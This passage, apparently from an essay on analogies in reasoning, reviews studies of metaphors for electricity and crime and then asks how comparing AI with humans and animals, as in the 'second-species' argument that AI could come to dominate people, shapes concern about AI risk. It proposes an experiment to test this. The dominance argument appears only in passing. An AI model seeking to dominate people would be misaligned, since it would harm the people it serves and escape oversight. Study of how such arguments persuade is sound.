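Experiments on other topics have had mixed results. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people often reason about electric current by comparing it with flowing water. In 1983 Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner found that students who pictured water did better on questions about batteries, while those who pictured a moving crowd did better on questions about resistors. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a report that described crime in a city as either a beast or a virus. Those who read about the beast were more likely to favour tougher policing. A 2014 follow-up by Gerard Steen and colleagues found no such effect.

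None of these studies isolates the effect of comparing AI with humans and animals. The AI Impacts survey comes closest, but its second-species argument is a general claim about dominance and differs from the other arguments in many ways besides its use of animals. A proper test would give several groups the same argument, with a grasshopper in one version, a golden retriever in another and no animal in a third. Researchers should also ask participants what they think the comparison proves, because someone could become more worried after hearing about the grasshopper and still misunderstand why it died.
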